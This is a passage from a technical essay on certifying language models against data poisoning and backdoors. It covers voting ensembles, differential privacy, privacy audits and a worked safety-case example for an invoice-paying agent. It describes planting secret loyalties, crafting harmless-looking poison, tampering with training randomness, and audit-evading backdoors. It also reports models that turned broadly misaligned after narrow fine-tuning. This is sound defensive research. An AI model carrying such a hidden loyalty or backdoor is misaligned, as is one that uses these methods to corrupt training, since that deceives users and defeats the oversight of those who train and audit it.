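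The methods also differ in how much computation they need. DPA trains 100 models once and reuses them, though it has to run them on many noisy copies of each input. The DP-SGD certificate needs many more training runs. Showing at least 99% agreement with 99.9% confidence takes 688 models, even if all of them give the same answer. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation but note that the training can run in parallel before deployment.

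### Other joint certificates

*On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) was an early attempt that treated training and prediction as one function and added noise to both the training data and the test input. The method worked in principle on part of MNIST, but the paper calls its effectiveness limited. *RAB* (2020) developed the approach further and tested it on MNIST, CIFAR-10, a set of larger photographs and a table of spam data.

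RAB adds Gaussian noise to every training image and trains on all of them, so the noise has to hide all the poisoned images at once. BagFlip instead uses bagging, where each model trains on a random sample that usually contains few poisoned examples. It then randomly changes some pixels and labels in the sample, and some pixels in the test image.

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) extends this combination to many other kinds of noise and attack. Sampling helps because it leaves fewer poisoned images for the noise to hide. Suppose an attacker can move each of 260 images in a training set of 13,000, and the test image, by a distance of 1. Without sampling, the noise has to hide a combined distance of √261, or about 16. A random sample of 100 training images contains two poisoned ones on average, which together with the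 test image give a combined distance of √3, or about 1.7.

RAB certified essentially nothing on the task of telling a 1 from a 7 once the attacker could poison more than 0.5% of the training images. Rose and Oprea certified over 45% of test images with 2% poisoned, or about 260 training images. This is a large improvement on RAB but not yet useful, because a program that always answers "1" would be right about half the time and no attack could change its answer. They also used 10,000 models for this result, compared with 1,000 for their CIFAR-10 experiments.

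*PECAN* needs no random noise. It splits the training data into shards and trains a model on each, as DPA does, then uses a program to try to prove that no trigger up to a given size can change each model's answer. Models without a proof abstain, and the certificate counts every abstention as a vote for the runner-up. If 70 of 100 models provably choose one label, 10 provably choose another and 20 abstain, the lead is 70 − 10 − 20 = 40 votes. The winning label is then safe against 20 insertions or deletions if the tie-breaking rule favors it.

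PECAN computes a certificate in seconds, while BagFlip takes hours. In tests against real attacks, PECAN reduced the attacks' average success rate from 90.2% to 0.7% for image patches and from 66.4% to 2.2% for disguised malware. Because it trains its models only once, PECAN seems more practical wherever a program can prove that the individual models resist triggers.

### Why prompts are harder than images

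All of these methods need a limit on how far a trigger can move the input, and the limits are tight even for images. One set of MNIST tests by Saxena and colleagues allowed a distance of 0.2, enough to change one pixel by a fifth of its brightness range. When Rose and Oprea let an attacker move each poisoned MNIST image by a distance of 2, adding noise gave almost no advantage over random sampling alone.

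Tokens can't be changed by small amounts the way pixel brightness can, so a developer could measure an attack by the number of tokens it changes, and smooth the prompt by randomly hiding some tokens in each copy. A copy protects against the trigger only if all of the trigger's tokens are hidden. With two possible answers, the certificate holds only if this happens in more than half of the copies, even if the model always gives the same answer without an attack. A one-token trigger therefore requires hiding more than 50% of the prompt. The share rises to 87% for five tokens, about the length of "the year is 2027", and to 93% for ten. A classifier might still recognize an angry review from the remaining words, but an assistant couldn't follow detailed instructions. A trigger such as Gen-Z slang can change nearly every token, so no useful amount of hiding would cover it.

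Adding a small patch to a photograph of a cat should not change its label, but changing one word of an instruction can rightly change the response. "Pay Ann" and "Pay Bob" differ by one word, and an agent that provably did the same thing for both would get at least one of them wrong. When an attacker writes the whole prompt, there may also be no original version to compare against.

The problem is easier when the attacker controls only a known part of the prompt. Ghitu and Wicker describe a defense by other researchers for systems that look up documents before answering. The model writes a separate answer from each document, and the system combines the answers. If an attacker controls one of ten documents, at most one of the ten answers can change, however long the trigger is. This applies the idea behind DPA to the prompt instead of the training data. But it covers only the documents, so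 a trigger in the user's own request would still reach the model for every answer.

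## Whether limits on data influence can limit value corruption

Defenses that hide a trigger or count votes on a prompt help only if the harm is in a single response. Value corruption is spread across thousands of ordinary responses. Differential privacy can still be informative here because its guarantee applies to the whole model.

### A bound on properties nobody can measure

The set S in the privacy inequality can be all models with a hidden loyalty to a particular politician. If clean training produces such a model 1% of the time and ε is 0.1, ten poisoned units can raise that chance to at most about 2.7%. To apply this bound, the developer has to define a hidden loyalty but doesn't have to be able to detect one.

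The same reasoning works for corruption that comes in degrees. If a perfect judge scored each model's slant from 0 to 1, the expected score after k changes would be at most e^(kε) times the expected score under clean training, plus the usual added term. This bound holds even if no one can build such a judge. For example, if clean training averages 0.02, ten poisoned units at ε = 0.1 can raise the average to at most about 0.054, ignoring the added term.

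This matters because detection works badly. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage users with extreme views to take harmful actions that would benefit one politician. The models behaved normally with everyone else. Five auditing methods that use only the models' text never exposed the loyalty unless the auditors knew which politician to ask about. Even then, the best method succeeded in only 17% of attempts. Methods that look inside the model might do better, but Lamerton and Roger didn't test them.

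The guarantee also doesn't depend on what the poisoned documents say. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) showed that poisoned data can survive all 11 data-level defenses it tested. A bound for ten poisoned units covers such data as well as it covers obvious propaganda. But the number of poisoned units has to come from records of who supplied the data, because reading the documents won't reveal poison that looks harmless.

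Differential privacy gives a much weaker bound on mild slants than on rare, extreme loyalties, because clean models have mild slants too. Suppose half of all clean training runs produce a model that leans slightly toward the politician and the other half produce one that leans slightly away. Ten poisoned units at ε = 0.1 could then raise the share leaning toward the politician from 50% to about 82%.

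### Why votes fit the problem less well

Voting gives one guarantee about whole models. If an attacker changes 100 documents and there are 500 shards, at least 400 of the voting models are exactly the ones clean training would have produced, including their values. But users see only the winning answers, and the certificate covers each answer separately.

A corrupted aim can take effect entirely through close decisions. Suppose an ensemble screens 1,000 job applicants and has a certificate for 900 clear decisions, while the other 100 are so close that the attacker can change any of them. If the attacker tipped all 100 toward the politician's allies, the hiring would be badly slanted, even though the developer could truthfully report that no attack within the budget changes more than 10% of decisions.

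A validity certificate for generated text also requires the developer to name the harmful output. This is difficult for value corruption because many ordinary sentences can slant a news summary, and most of them would be fine in some other summary. Differential privacy doesn't have this requirement, so it suits value corruption better in theory, even though voting gives better numerical results in practice.

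### How much data a corrupted aim takes

Lamerton and Roger also trained a simple backdoor in which one fixed sentence makes the model declare its love for the politician. The backdoor worked every time after 896 training examples. Training the loyalty took about 60,000 conversations, and it then appeared in about 70% of the test conversations that should have triggered it. Lamerton and Roger attribute the difference to the complexity of the behavior.

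That is encouraging for a developer who can show that outsiders supplied only a few hundred examples. But fewer than 60,000 might be enough, because Lamerton and Roger didn't search for the smallest dataset that works, and theirs included many conversations in which the model refuses, added to keep the loyalty from showing up in the wrong places. Diluting the poisoned data wouldn't have helped much either. When they reduced the poisoned share from 12.5% to 3.1% while keeping the number of poisoned exposures about the same, the loyalty still appeared in 55.5% of the relevant test conversations.

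An attacker may also need less data if the model has already learned the character the attacker wants. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that broad misbehavior after narrow training depends on a pattern of internal activity that the model had before that training. Blocking the pattern during fine-tuning prevented the misbehavior, and adding the pattern to a model that hadn't been fine-tuned produced the misbehavior. If this is right, an attacker only has to make the model act on something it has already learned, rather than teach it bad values from scratch. Nobody knows how few documents it would take to create a lasting loyalty to a chosen person this way.

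Either way, the attacks are far beyond what current proofs cover.

### Clean training can produce bad values too

Every guarantee here compares poisoned training with clean training. If 30% of clean runs produce a model that deceives its users, even perfect protection, with ε and δ both zero, leaves the figure at 30%.

Training sometimes goes wrong even without an attacker. In July 2025, people found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering political questions. xAI said it hadn't intended this. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models that learn to cheat on their training tasks can then misbehave more generally.

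If nobody can measure a property, the developer doesn't know how often clean training produces it, so a bound of 2.7 times that unknown rate is a weak claim for a safety case.

A symmetry argument can sometimes bound how likely a clean model is to have a hidden loyalty to a particular person. Suppose there are 1,000 politicians about whom the training data is roughly equally favorable, and clean models have at most one hidden loyalty on average. Then the chance of a loyalty to a given politician averages at most 0.1%, and ten poisoned units at ε = 0.1 can raise that to at most about 0.27%. The argument is fairly convincing for an obscure local official, but much less so for a head of government or the model's own developer, whom a clean model may already favor and whose secret influence would matter most.

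A developer can also accept the limitation and use the theorem only to rule out poisoning as an additional cause of value corruption, but the case against corruption then depends mostly on the argument about clean training.

### Data and rewards that the developer chose

A budget of k changes makes sense when most of the data is good and a few items are bad, but many failures don't fit this description. The best-studied example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions.

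Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The original model never did this. On a broader set of 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Similar training didn't have this effect when the user in each example explicitly asked for insecure code, say for teaching. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the apparent intent behind the code as well as to the code itself.

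All 6,000 examples pushed in the same direction, so removing ten would leave 5,990 still doing so. A certificate for k = 10 would be valid, but it would not limit the combined effect of all 6,000.

It is unclear how common the problem is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Stopping training early let models learn the task without becoming misaligned. Betley and colleagues were less hopeful about early stopping, because their open model kept getting better at the task after misalignment began to appear. Both findings can be right if developers differ in how much task performance they will give up.

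Developers also can't easily tell in advance which datasets are dangerous. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts surveyed beforehand failed to predict emergent misalignment. It also finds that general misalignment is a more stable and efficient solution for the model than misbehaving only on the narrow task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the cause as contested.

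Outsiders with a small share of the data seem less likely to cause this kind of failure. Betley and colleagues describe another group's experiments in which at least 75% of the examples had to be insecure code for the failure to appear. The narrow loyalty, by contrast, survived at a share of 3.1%. One plausible reason is that clean examples train against a general change in behavior but rarely include the condition that triggers a narrow one. No theorem guarantees this experimental pattern.

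Reward signals are even harder to fit into a budget. In reinforcement learning, the reward affects the update from every response, so if it favors flattery, there is no small set of bad examples to remove.

A developer could respond by limiting the influence of larger units of data. For example, if the fine-tuning data comes from ten independently collected datasets, the developer can try to limit the influence of each whole dataset. But, as with rare facts, a model that hardly depends on any one dataset can't learn a skill that appears in only one of them.

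The approach works best when the datasets share a skill and differ in their faults. Narang and colleagues tested their consensus method on four models that had all learned to classify users' requests, while one to three of them had also learned to give bad medical advice. A student model trained on the responses all four agreed on classified 86% to 88% of requests correctly, compared with 66% before fine-tuning. It gave bad medical advice in at most 5% of responses, even when three of the four models had learned to give it. In that case, requiring agreement from only three models led to bad advice in 36 of 80 responses.

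These results have no accompanying proof, and models with the same role had trained on the same data, so the test provides little evidence about independently collected datasets. If every dataset has the same flaw, or one reward model scores all of them, the models will also agree on the flaw.

### When one model generates or grades the data

A training set of a million examples may still depend on a single source. If one AI model wrote or graded most of the examples, the sensible unit of protection is that model, and changing that one unit changes most of the dataset.

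Research on subliminal learning shows that training examples may reveal little about what a model learns from them. In the standard experiment, a "teacher" model with a preference for some animal writes lists of numbers. A "student" that started out identical to the teacher trains on the lists and picks up the preference. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes the patterns in such data as invisible to human inspection.

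A teacher can pass on a bias by selecting data it didn't write. Magistrali and colleagues had a neutral student write lists of numbers and a biased judge choose between them. Training the student on up to 10,000 of the preferred lists, or 30,000 comparisons, could shift it toward the judge's favorite animal, although each comparison carried only one bit of information. The effect varied by animal.

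Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found the same kind of transfer when the student learned only from a judge's scores on its own outputs. They established it in 17 of 48 settings with small models. The shifts were small, such as a change of about 7% in the relative likelihood of two animals' names. But judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers could also pass on those tendencies.

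Researchers disagree about how much subliminal learning matters. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect disappears when training updates all the parameters, and that it depends heavily on the wording around the examples. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that other researchers who see the effect only under low-rank training consider that training the mechanism, not an artifact. When its own experiments passed seven traits down through generations of models, the traits mostly faded or held steady.

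Using a judge from a different model family may help, since Kim and Choi detected no transfer in that case. But it doesn't prevent all transfer. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes selected subsets of ordinary preference data that passed on misalignment, or a tendency to flatter users, to several different models.

The counting problem would remain even if subliminal learning turned out not to matter in practice, because a corrupted judge can give slanted answers higher scores. If a judge's bias flips 1% of 30,000 labels, PrivDPO's label guarantee at ε = 0.5 allows those 300 flips to multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e^150, or about 10⁶⁵.

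Three judges voting on each label would do better than one, since a single corrupted judge could then decide only the comparisons on which the other two disagree. If they disagree on 20% of the 30,000 comparisons, the corrupted judge still controls 6,000 labels, far too many for a useful bound on the later training. The judges also have to be independent, and three judges fine-tuned from the same base model may all inherit a fault from it.

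Post-processing gives a stronger guarantee when outsiders may have poisoned the judge's own training data and the developer trained the judge with differential privacy. The judge's guarantee then extends to any student that learns only from that judge, however many responses the judge grades. If ten poisoned documents can multiply the chance of any bad judge by at most 2.7, the same limit applies to the chance of any bad student. If the student also trains on the same web data as the judge, the ε of that second stage adds to the ε of the first.

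So AI-generated data doesn't necessarily weaken a guarantee if the guarantee starts with the model that generated the data. But a judge as weak as VaultGemma would be of little use for training a modern assistant.

### People who control the training code

The proofs assume an honest developer, but someone who can change the code, the random numbers or the finished parameters can corrupt the model's values without altering any training documents.

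*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how a model's trainer can hide a backdoor in it. In the paper's running example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could plant a backdoor that approves any application after a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount. One construction works for any classifier, and nobody without a secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.

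Another construction is a more serious problem for data certificates because the company uses clean data and the prescribed training algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers. Even an inspector with the training data and a complete description of the model can't efficiently detect the tampering. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and covers only simple models, not language models. But it shows that clean data and the prescribed algorithm aren't enough to guarantee that a model hasn't been tampered with.

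Differentially private training adds a lot of random noise, which an insider could tamper with. With VaultGemma's settings and a billion parameters, the noise added in a single step is about 19,000 times as long as a clipped gradient. An insider who chose that noise could influence the model much more than the 250 poisoned documents could. Noise that always pointed in the same direction would fail a simple statistical check, but the result for simpler models suggests that a careful insider might be able to disguise the tampering.

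Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers, or that several parties could generate them together, with the company proving that it ran the agreed computation. Such proofs take considerably more work than the training itself. They also don't help much when the customer relies on the company to design the training procedure.

Secret loyalties make insiders a central concern. Lamerton and Roger cite an argument that models secretly loyal to the leaders of an institution could help those leaders seize power. An executive of an AI company could more easily have someone edit the written principles that an AI judge uses for grading than sneak documents into a web crawl. That edit would change the reward on every example while leaving k at zero. Restricting who can alter the training pipeline, executives included, addresses this threat much more directly than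 a smaller ε.

### Which routes the guarantees cover

In the table, "bounded in principle" means that a theorem applies, but nobody has trained a useful language model with settings strong enough to make the theorem's limit informative. "Bounded at today's numbers" means that an existing method gives an informative limit, sometimes a loose one.

| Route to corruption | Status | Why |
|---|---|---|
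| One poisoned sequence in pretraining | Bounded at today's numbers | VaultGemma's guarantee limits the increase in any bad outcome to a factor of 7.4 |
| 250 poisoned documents in pretraining | Bounded in principle | They fill at least 411 sequences, and VaultGemma's bound is vacuous at 13 |
| Ten users who flip one preference label each | Bounded at today's numbers | PrivDPO at ε = 0.5 allows a factor of 148, which is informative only for rare outcomes |
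| Poisoned fine-tuning data that changes one tool choice | Bounded at today's numbers | A vote of 500 models can certify it, if the base model is clean |
| Poisoned fine-tuning data that tilts many close decisions | Bounded in principle | Voting certificates are weakest where the vote is close |
| A narrow loyalty taught with 60,000 conversations | Bounded in principle | Limiting the increase to a factor of 10 takes an ε of about 0.00004 per conversation |
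| One corrupt supplier among several | Bounded in principle | The whole supplier has to be the unit, and suppliers may work together |
| Poison in the training data of an AI judge | Bounded in principle | Students inherit the guarantee only if the judge's own training had one |
| A corrupted model that writes or grades most of the data | Not covered | Changing one unit changes most of the training signal |
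| Bad values that arise from clean training | Not covered | The guarantee is relative to clean training |
| A harmful dataset or reward that the developer chose | Not covered | No small set of examples is responsible |
| An insider who alters code, random numbers or parameters | Not covered | The proof assumes that the stated procedure ran honestly |

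## Writing and checking the claim in a safety case

Poisoned fine-tuning data that changes a tool call makes a good example for a complete claim because it is one of the few routes to corruption where an existing proof gives an informative number. All figures in the example are invented.

A company sells an agent that reads invoices and pays them. It fine-tunes an open base model on 50,000 examples from 2,500 business customers, with at most 20 from each. A hash of the account number assigns all of a customer's examples to one of 500 shards, and the company trains a separate copy of the model on each shard. Each of the 500 models proposes a complete tool call, including the payee and the amount, and two votes count as the same only if every detail matches. A payment goes out without human approval only if its tool call leads every other by at least 201 votes.

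> Top claim: No group of up to 100 customer accounts has used the fine-tuning data to make this agent send a payment without human approval.
>
> Proved step: For any payment that the agent sent without approval, the vote would have chosen the same payment if the company had trained the models without those accounts' examples and the agent had faced the same request and earlier steps.

Leaving out 100 accounts changes at most 100 shards and therefore at most 100 votes, so a lead of 201 shrinks to 1 at worst. The proof does not require knowing which accounts are malicious or what trigger they planted.

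The phrase "the same earlier steps" leaves a gap, because poison could change those steps. Suppose the agent takes notes on an invoice before paying it, and the vote on the notes is close. Poison could change the result of that vote and add "this supplier has changed banks" to the notes. Even clean models would then vote by a wide margin to pay the wrong account. The company therefore has to apply the 201-vote rule to every step that led to the payment, and ask for approval if any step fell short. Models rarely write identical notes, so in practice the agent's earlier steps would have to be choices from a list or text copied from the invoice.

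The top claim also doesn't cover invoices whose wording would fool clean models. A broader claim that the agent makes no unauthorized payments needs experiments with such invoices as well.

| Assumption | Evidence that supports it | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| The base model has no backdoor | Records of who trained it and on what, tests for backdoors, a second ensemble built on an unrelated base model | The base model proposes a disputed payment before any fine-tuning, or the two ensembles disagree by a wide margin |
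| The training code did what the proof describes | Code review, and an outside party that retrains randomly chosen shards | A retrained model votes differently from the original |
| One account affects one shard | Test insertions that change only one shard's files | An insertion changes two or more |
| Attackers control at most 100 accounts | Identity checks, payment histories, limits on contributions from new accounts | Accounts that opened together, share an address or send nearly identical examples |
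| The deployed agent is the certified one | Cryptographic fingerprints of the 500 models, the prompt and the vote-counting code | A fingerprint differs, or a replayed request gives a different vote count |

The retraining check works because, in a voting defense, training on the same shard always produces the same model. If an insider had tampered with 100 of the 500 models, an auditor who retrained 20 at random would have only about a 1% chance of missing every altered one, and would use 4% of the original training compute. The auditor needs an independent copy of the data and, ideally, independently written code, because rerunning the company's own program would reproduce its bugs.

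The fourth assumption is the weakest because identity checks can fail, but the company can repair this claim after deployment. If investigators find a ring of 140 fake accounts, the company can raise the required lead to 281 votes the same day, then delete the fake accounts' examples and retrain at most 140 models. If it logged the vote counts, it can also review every past payment with a lead below 281, since the ring could have caused only those payments.

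### Checking a voting defense

The third assumption is easy to test. An engineer adds one example to the raw data, rebuilds all 500 shards and compares the files' fingerprints before and after. This requires no training, so the engineer can repeat it hundreds of times with awkward cases, such as an empty example, a very long one or a near copy of an existing one. The test would have caught the averages over the whole training set that Levine and Feizi found in their borrowed code. It doesn't catch influence through people's decisions. If engineers choose the learning rate using results on all the data, poison could affect that choice and so reach every model. They should choose it using separate, trusted data.

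When the hash depends on an example's content, exact copies land in the same shard, but changing a single character usually sends a copy to a different one. If someone posts 250 slightly different versions of a document, they will land in about 197 of 500 shards. The certificate is still correct if the developer counts these as 250 changes, but not if the developer counts them as one because they look like the same document.

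Removing near copies before splitting the data can let one inserted page change several shards. If an attacker's page resembles two clean pages that would have gone to two other shards, the software may group all three and keep only the attacker's, which changes three shards. Removing duplicates separately within each shard avoids this, but near copies in different shards remain, and each one still uses up part of the budget.

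The company can check for a shared fault in the base model by running it alone on logged requests. If the base model already proposes the payment, the wide lead is weak evidence about the fine-tuning data. A second ensemble built on another developer's base model would help more, because a backdoor in only one base model couldn't control both votes. But the two base models may have trained on the same poisoned web pages.

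### Auditing a model trained with noise

A developer who uses differential privacy can't check the guarantee by replaying votes, because it depends on how the code formed batches, clipped gradients and generated noise, none of which is visible in the finished model. Balle and McKenna (2025) acknowledge that DP-SGD is hard to implement correctly at the scale of modern models. Their *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* announces the Google software library whose components VaultGemma used.

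VaultGemma's training shows how a small coding mistake could be serious. Each update combined 64 partial batches, and each partial batch received its own share of the noise. When independent noise is added together, its size grows with the square root of the number of pieces, so each share should be an eighth the size of the total. A programmer who divided by 64 instead would add only an eighth of the intended noise. The main symptom would be a model that performed better than expected, which people are unlikely to investigate as a bug.

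The sampling can also differ from what the proof assumes. VaultGemma's guarantee relies on random batches, and each sequence appears in about four of them. If the same system had read the data four times in a fixed order, standard accounting would give an ε of about 25 instead of 2. Shuffling the data before each pass would give an ε somewhere in between. Google did sample at random, with a cap on batch size. The published hardware settings imply a cap of 524,288 sequences, about 6,300 more than the average batch, while random batch sizes typically vary by only about 720. A batch would almost never have exceeded the cap, and the accounting method allowed for that case.

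Privacy auditing tests the whole procedure by planting examples, often called canaries, and trying to detect their influence. In the approach that Jagielski and colleagues used in 2020, the auditor trains many models with a planted example and many without it, then applies a test that guesses which is which. The privacy inequality requires

ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate).

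Suppose the test labels as "planted" 200 of 1,000 models trained on the example and 10 of 1,000 models trained without it. The ratio is 20, which gives an ε of about 3.0, or at least 2.3 after allowing for sampling error. A developer who claimed ε = 2 has therefore made a mistake. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) used this method to show with near certainty that a published implementation did not meet its stated guarantee.

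Nobody can train 2,000 large language models for an audit, so *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) proposes a method that needs only one run. The auditor flips a coin for each of many examples, called canaries, to decide whether to include it in the training data, trains the model once, and then guesses the result of every flip. If the model satisfies a claimed ε of 1 with δ of zero, each guess has at most a 73% chance of being right. With 1,000 canaries, 780 correct guesses would therefore be strong evidence against the claim.

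An audit can refute a guarantee but can't confirm one, since a low score may only mean that the auditor's test was weak. When fine-tuning starts from a base model that hasn't been tampered with, audits that examine only the finished model typically detect a quarter of the permitted ε or less, and some developers accept a large ε for this reason. But whoever supplies the base model can set its parameters so that one chosen example always changes a particular parameter as much as clipping allows, while no other example affects that parameter. *Privacy Backdoors and the Tightness of DP-SGD* (Anshumaan, Chauhan and Choudhary, 2026) explains this attack, which comes from earlier work by Feng and Tramèr. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with such a base model, Anshumaan and colleagues detected 64% to 72% of the permitted ε.

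A clean base model matters for both methods, in different ways. The theorem for private fine-tuning holds even if the base model is malicious, but the extra protection that audits seem to show does not hold. A safety case should use the proven ε and cite an audit only as evidence that the code works.

The choice of canary also matters. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) works out when recovering a planted secret refutes a privacy claim. With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, a one-digit secret that anyone can guess 10% of the time can leak up to 74% of the time without violating the guarantee. For a random six-digit code, the limit is about seven in a million, so recovering it reliably would refute the claim.

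Many audits only check how well the model predicts the planted text and don't try to recover the secret. Che and colleagues built a language model with over a billion parameters that passed such audits, yet reproduced a hidden text word for word when given a reserved trigger. Hiding text this completely requires control of the training run, which someone who only contributes documents doesn't have. Still, a developer shouldn't present a clean result from this kind of audit as evidence that the model has no backdoor.

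### Did VaultGemma memorize its training data?

Researchers disagree about a test of VaultGemma that appears at first to refute its guarantee. Google drew about a million samples uniformly from the different sources in the training data. It gave the model 50 tokens from each sample and checked whether the next 50 it generated matched the original, either exactly or with up to 10% of the tokens changed. Every earlier Gemma model, all trained without differential privacy, had memorized a detectable amount. *VaultGemma* reports no detectable memorization for the private model.

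In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, a 2026 workshop paper, Diwan, Wang and Alabi reported a very different result from nearly the same test. They had no access to Google's training data, so they took passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They kept the 14,460 passages that appeared at least five times in the Pile, had a first half that always led to the same second half, and didn't simply repeat themselves.

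| Model | Exact match | Up to 10% of tokens changed |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma (1 billion parameters) | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma (7 billion) | 13.6% | 21.2% |

With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's exact rate rose to 9.8%. When the model had to continue for 75 tokens instead of 50, the rate fell to 4.3%. In a separate test, Diwan and colleagues asked the model for the contact details of people with common first names, and 2 of 200 answers matched real people. They say this isn't calibrated evidence of memorization.

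The two sets of passages differ mainly in repetition. A uniform sample consists mostly of text that appears once or a few times, while Diwan and colleagues looked for text that many pages copy. VaultGemma's guarantee weakens quickly as a passage is repeated more often. The guarantee also limits only how much seeing a passage raises the model's chance of producing it. A model may easily complete a standard software license or a list of US states whether or not it saw that passage in training.

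Suppose that none of the 14,460 passages were guessable and that each appeared in at most ten training sequences. By the group privacy formula, the guarantee would then limit the average rate of exact matches to about 0.8%. The measured rate was 7.6%, so if Google's implementation is correct, most of the matches must involve guessable text or passages that appeared in more than ten sequences.

More than ten copies is quite plausible. VaultGemma's dataset is dozens of times larger than the Pile, and Google repeated some documents, so a passage that appears five times in the Pile may appear far more often in VaultGemma's data. One of the successes was the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of 40 characters that software uses to identify files. The chance of guessing half of one is about one in 10²⁴. If it had appeared in only five sequences, the guarantee would have kept the chance of reproducing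 it below one in a million. At 12 sequences, the limit is 46%. The hash of a popular software package can appear in thousands of code repositories.

Guessable text probably accounts for some of the rest. Diwan and colleagues criticize Google's samples because some may be easy to predict, and cite evidence that models can complete text they never trained on. The same objection applies to their passages, since a passage with only one recorded continuation can still be predictable. Che and colleagues make the general point that differential privacy limits extraction only when the text is hard enough to guess, and that k copies raise the required difficulty by kε/ln 2 bits, or 2.9 bits per copy at ε = 2.

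Both measurements are therefore compatible with the guarantee, but neither tests it very well. Google could settle most of the question by counting how often each of the 14,460 passages appeared in the training data and testing a model trained without them. A better audit would plant random strings in the training data, with 1, 5, 20 or 100 copies of each. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) similarly studies how extraction changes as sensitive text becomes more frequent in fine-tuning data.

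For a poisoning claim, the workshop result is the more relevant of the two, because an attacker also repeats the same lesson many times.

### Tracking, filtering and auditing

Companies have other ways to keep poison out of a model. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note that the group published in January, is about attackers who give an advanced model a secret loyalty. The attacker could be a foreign power, an employee or a misaligned AI system. The note sorts defenses into three plans:

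- In Plan A, the company prevents anyone from swapping a widely deployed model for another, audits the trained model, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all the training data.
- Plan B is the same without the record of the data.
- Plan C has only the audits, which the note suspects is the current situation at the leading companies.

Under Plan C, a certificate would be almost useless because an attacker could train a disloyal model separately and substitute it for the certified one, without poisoning anything. Plan B prevents that substitution but doesn't provide a record of the training data. A certificate needs Plan A because, without that record, nobody can say how many examples an attacker added, so k is a guess.

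Tamper-proof records establish much of what the theorem assumes. They can show who contributed each example, confirm that no untracked data entered the training run, and let an outside party retrain a shard from the same files. They can also identify data created after training began, which the usual proofs don't cover.

The certificate in turn covers poison that looks harmless, which records and filters can miss. Forethought describes how an attacker might make such poison by copying a partly trained model, training the copy to be disloyal, and then searching for innocent-looking examples that push the original's parameters in the same direction. A complete record would list all these examples without revealing that anything was wrong. A theorem for k examples covers up to k of them, but if the attacker can insert more than k, say 50,000, only detection or better access controls will help.

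Certificates also need less secrecy than filters. Forethought worries about attackers who practise against a company's filters until they find data that gets through, and suggests restricting who knows how the filters work. A certificate doesn't need this protection, so the company can publish everything except the random numbers used to generate any noise, and let critics check the certificate.

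Audits provide evidence about the base model and about what clean training produces, which the certificate doesn't cover. They may also become easier when a certificate rules out small attacks, since an attacker who needs thousands of poisoned examples leaves more evidence than one who needs fifty. Nobody seems to have tested this, but Forethought's proposed experiments could. In them, a red team plants a loyalty, a blue team tries to detect it, and the losing side gets more powers each round. If the blue team had a voting certificate, the red team would have to exceed the certificate's budget of poisoned examples, and the experiment could measure how much more often the red team gets caught.

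### Where certificates are affordable

These methods are currently least suited to pretraining a whole model with a strong certificate, as VaultGemma's results show. Voting reduces accuracy far less on easy tasks with few possible answers, and noise reduces it less when only a small adjustment to a model needs protection. The methods are therefore better suited to the smaller models and datasets used alongside a language model.

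The most promising place to start is the classifier that screens a model's outputs for dangerous content. It gives one of two answers, learns from a labeled dataset of moderate size, and processes a text in one pass instead of generating text token by token. It is also a realistic target for attackers, because researchers have backdoored a safety classifier with a few dozen poisoned examples.

Suppose a company splits the classifier's training data into 300 shards, trains a model on each, and lets a text through only if at least 201 of the 300 models classify it as harmless. Fifty insertions can change at most 50 votes, so at least 151 models would still have classified the text as harmless without them. An attacker limited to 50 insertions can therefore cause false alarms, but cannot get a dangerous text through if a majority of the models would have flagged it without the insertions. The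 drawback is that the company also blocks harmless texts on which the models disagree, and a small test would show how many.

A small classifier also makes the base model easier to vouch for. By the usual rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters needs about two billion tokens of pretraining. A company could license that much text from publishers instead of taking it from the open web. The 300 models together would have 30 billion parameters, which is a lot for a filter but manageable beside a large assistant.

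Reward models, which score responses during reinforcement learning, are a reasonable next step. Their training data often comes from contractors or users, and comparing two responses has only two possible outcomes. If the reward model is an ensemble, the company can use only the comparisons where the vote margin is wide enough to certify. Poison then can't reverse any label the company uses, but it can still influence which close comparisons the company drops, so the model trained on those labels isn't fully certified. Training the reward model with differential privacy would avoid this gap if ε were small enough.

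Safety fine-tuning, which teaches a model what to refuse, also uses limited data from sources that a company can track. The results for PrivDPO and private reinforcement learning suggest that the loss of accuracy can be tolerable at this stage. However, a claim about the assistant itself would still depend on an uncertified base model.

### Formal guarantees and their critics

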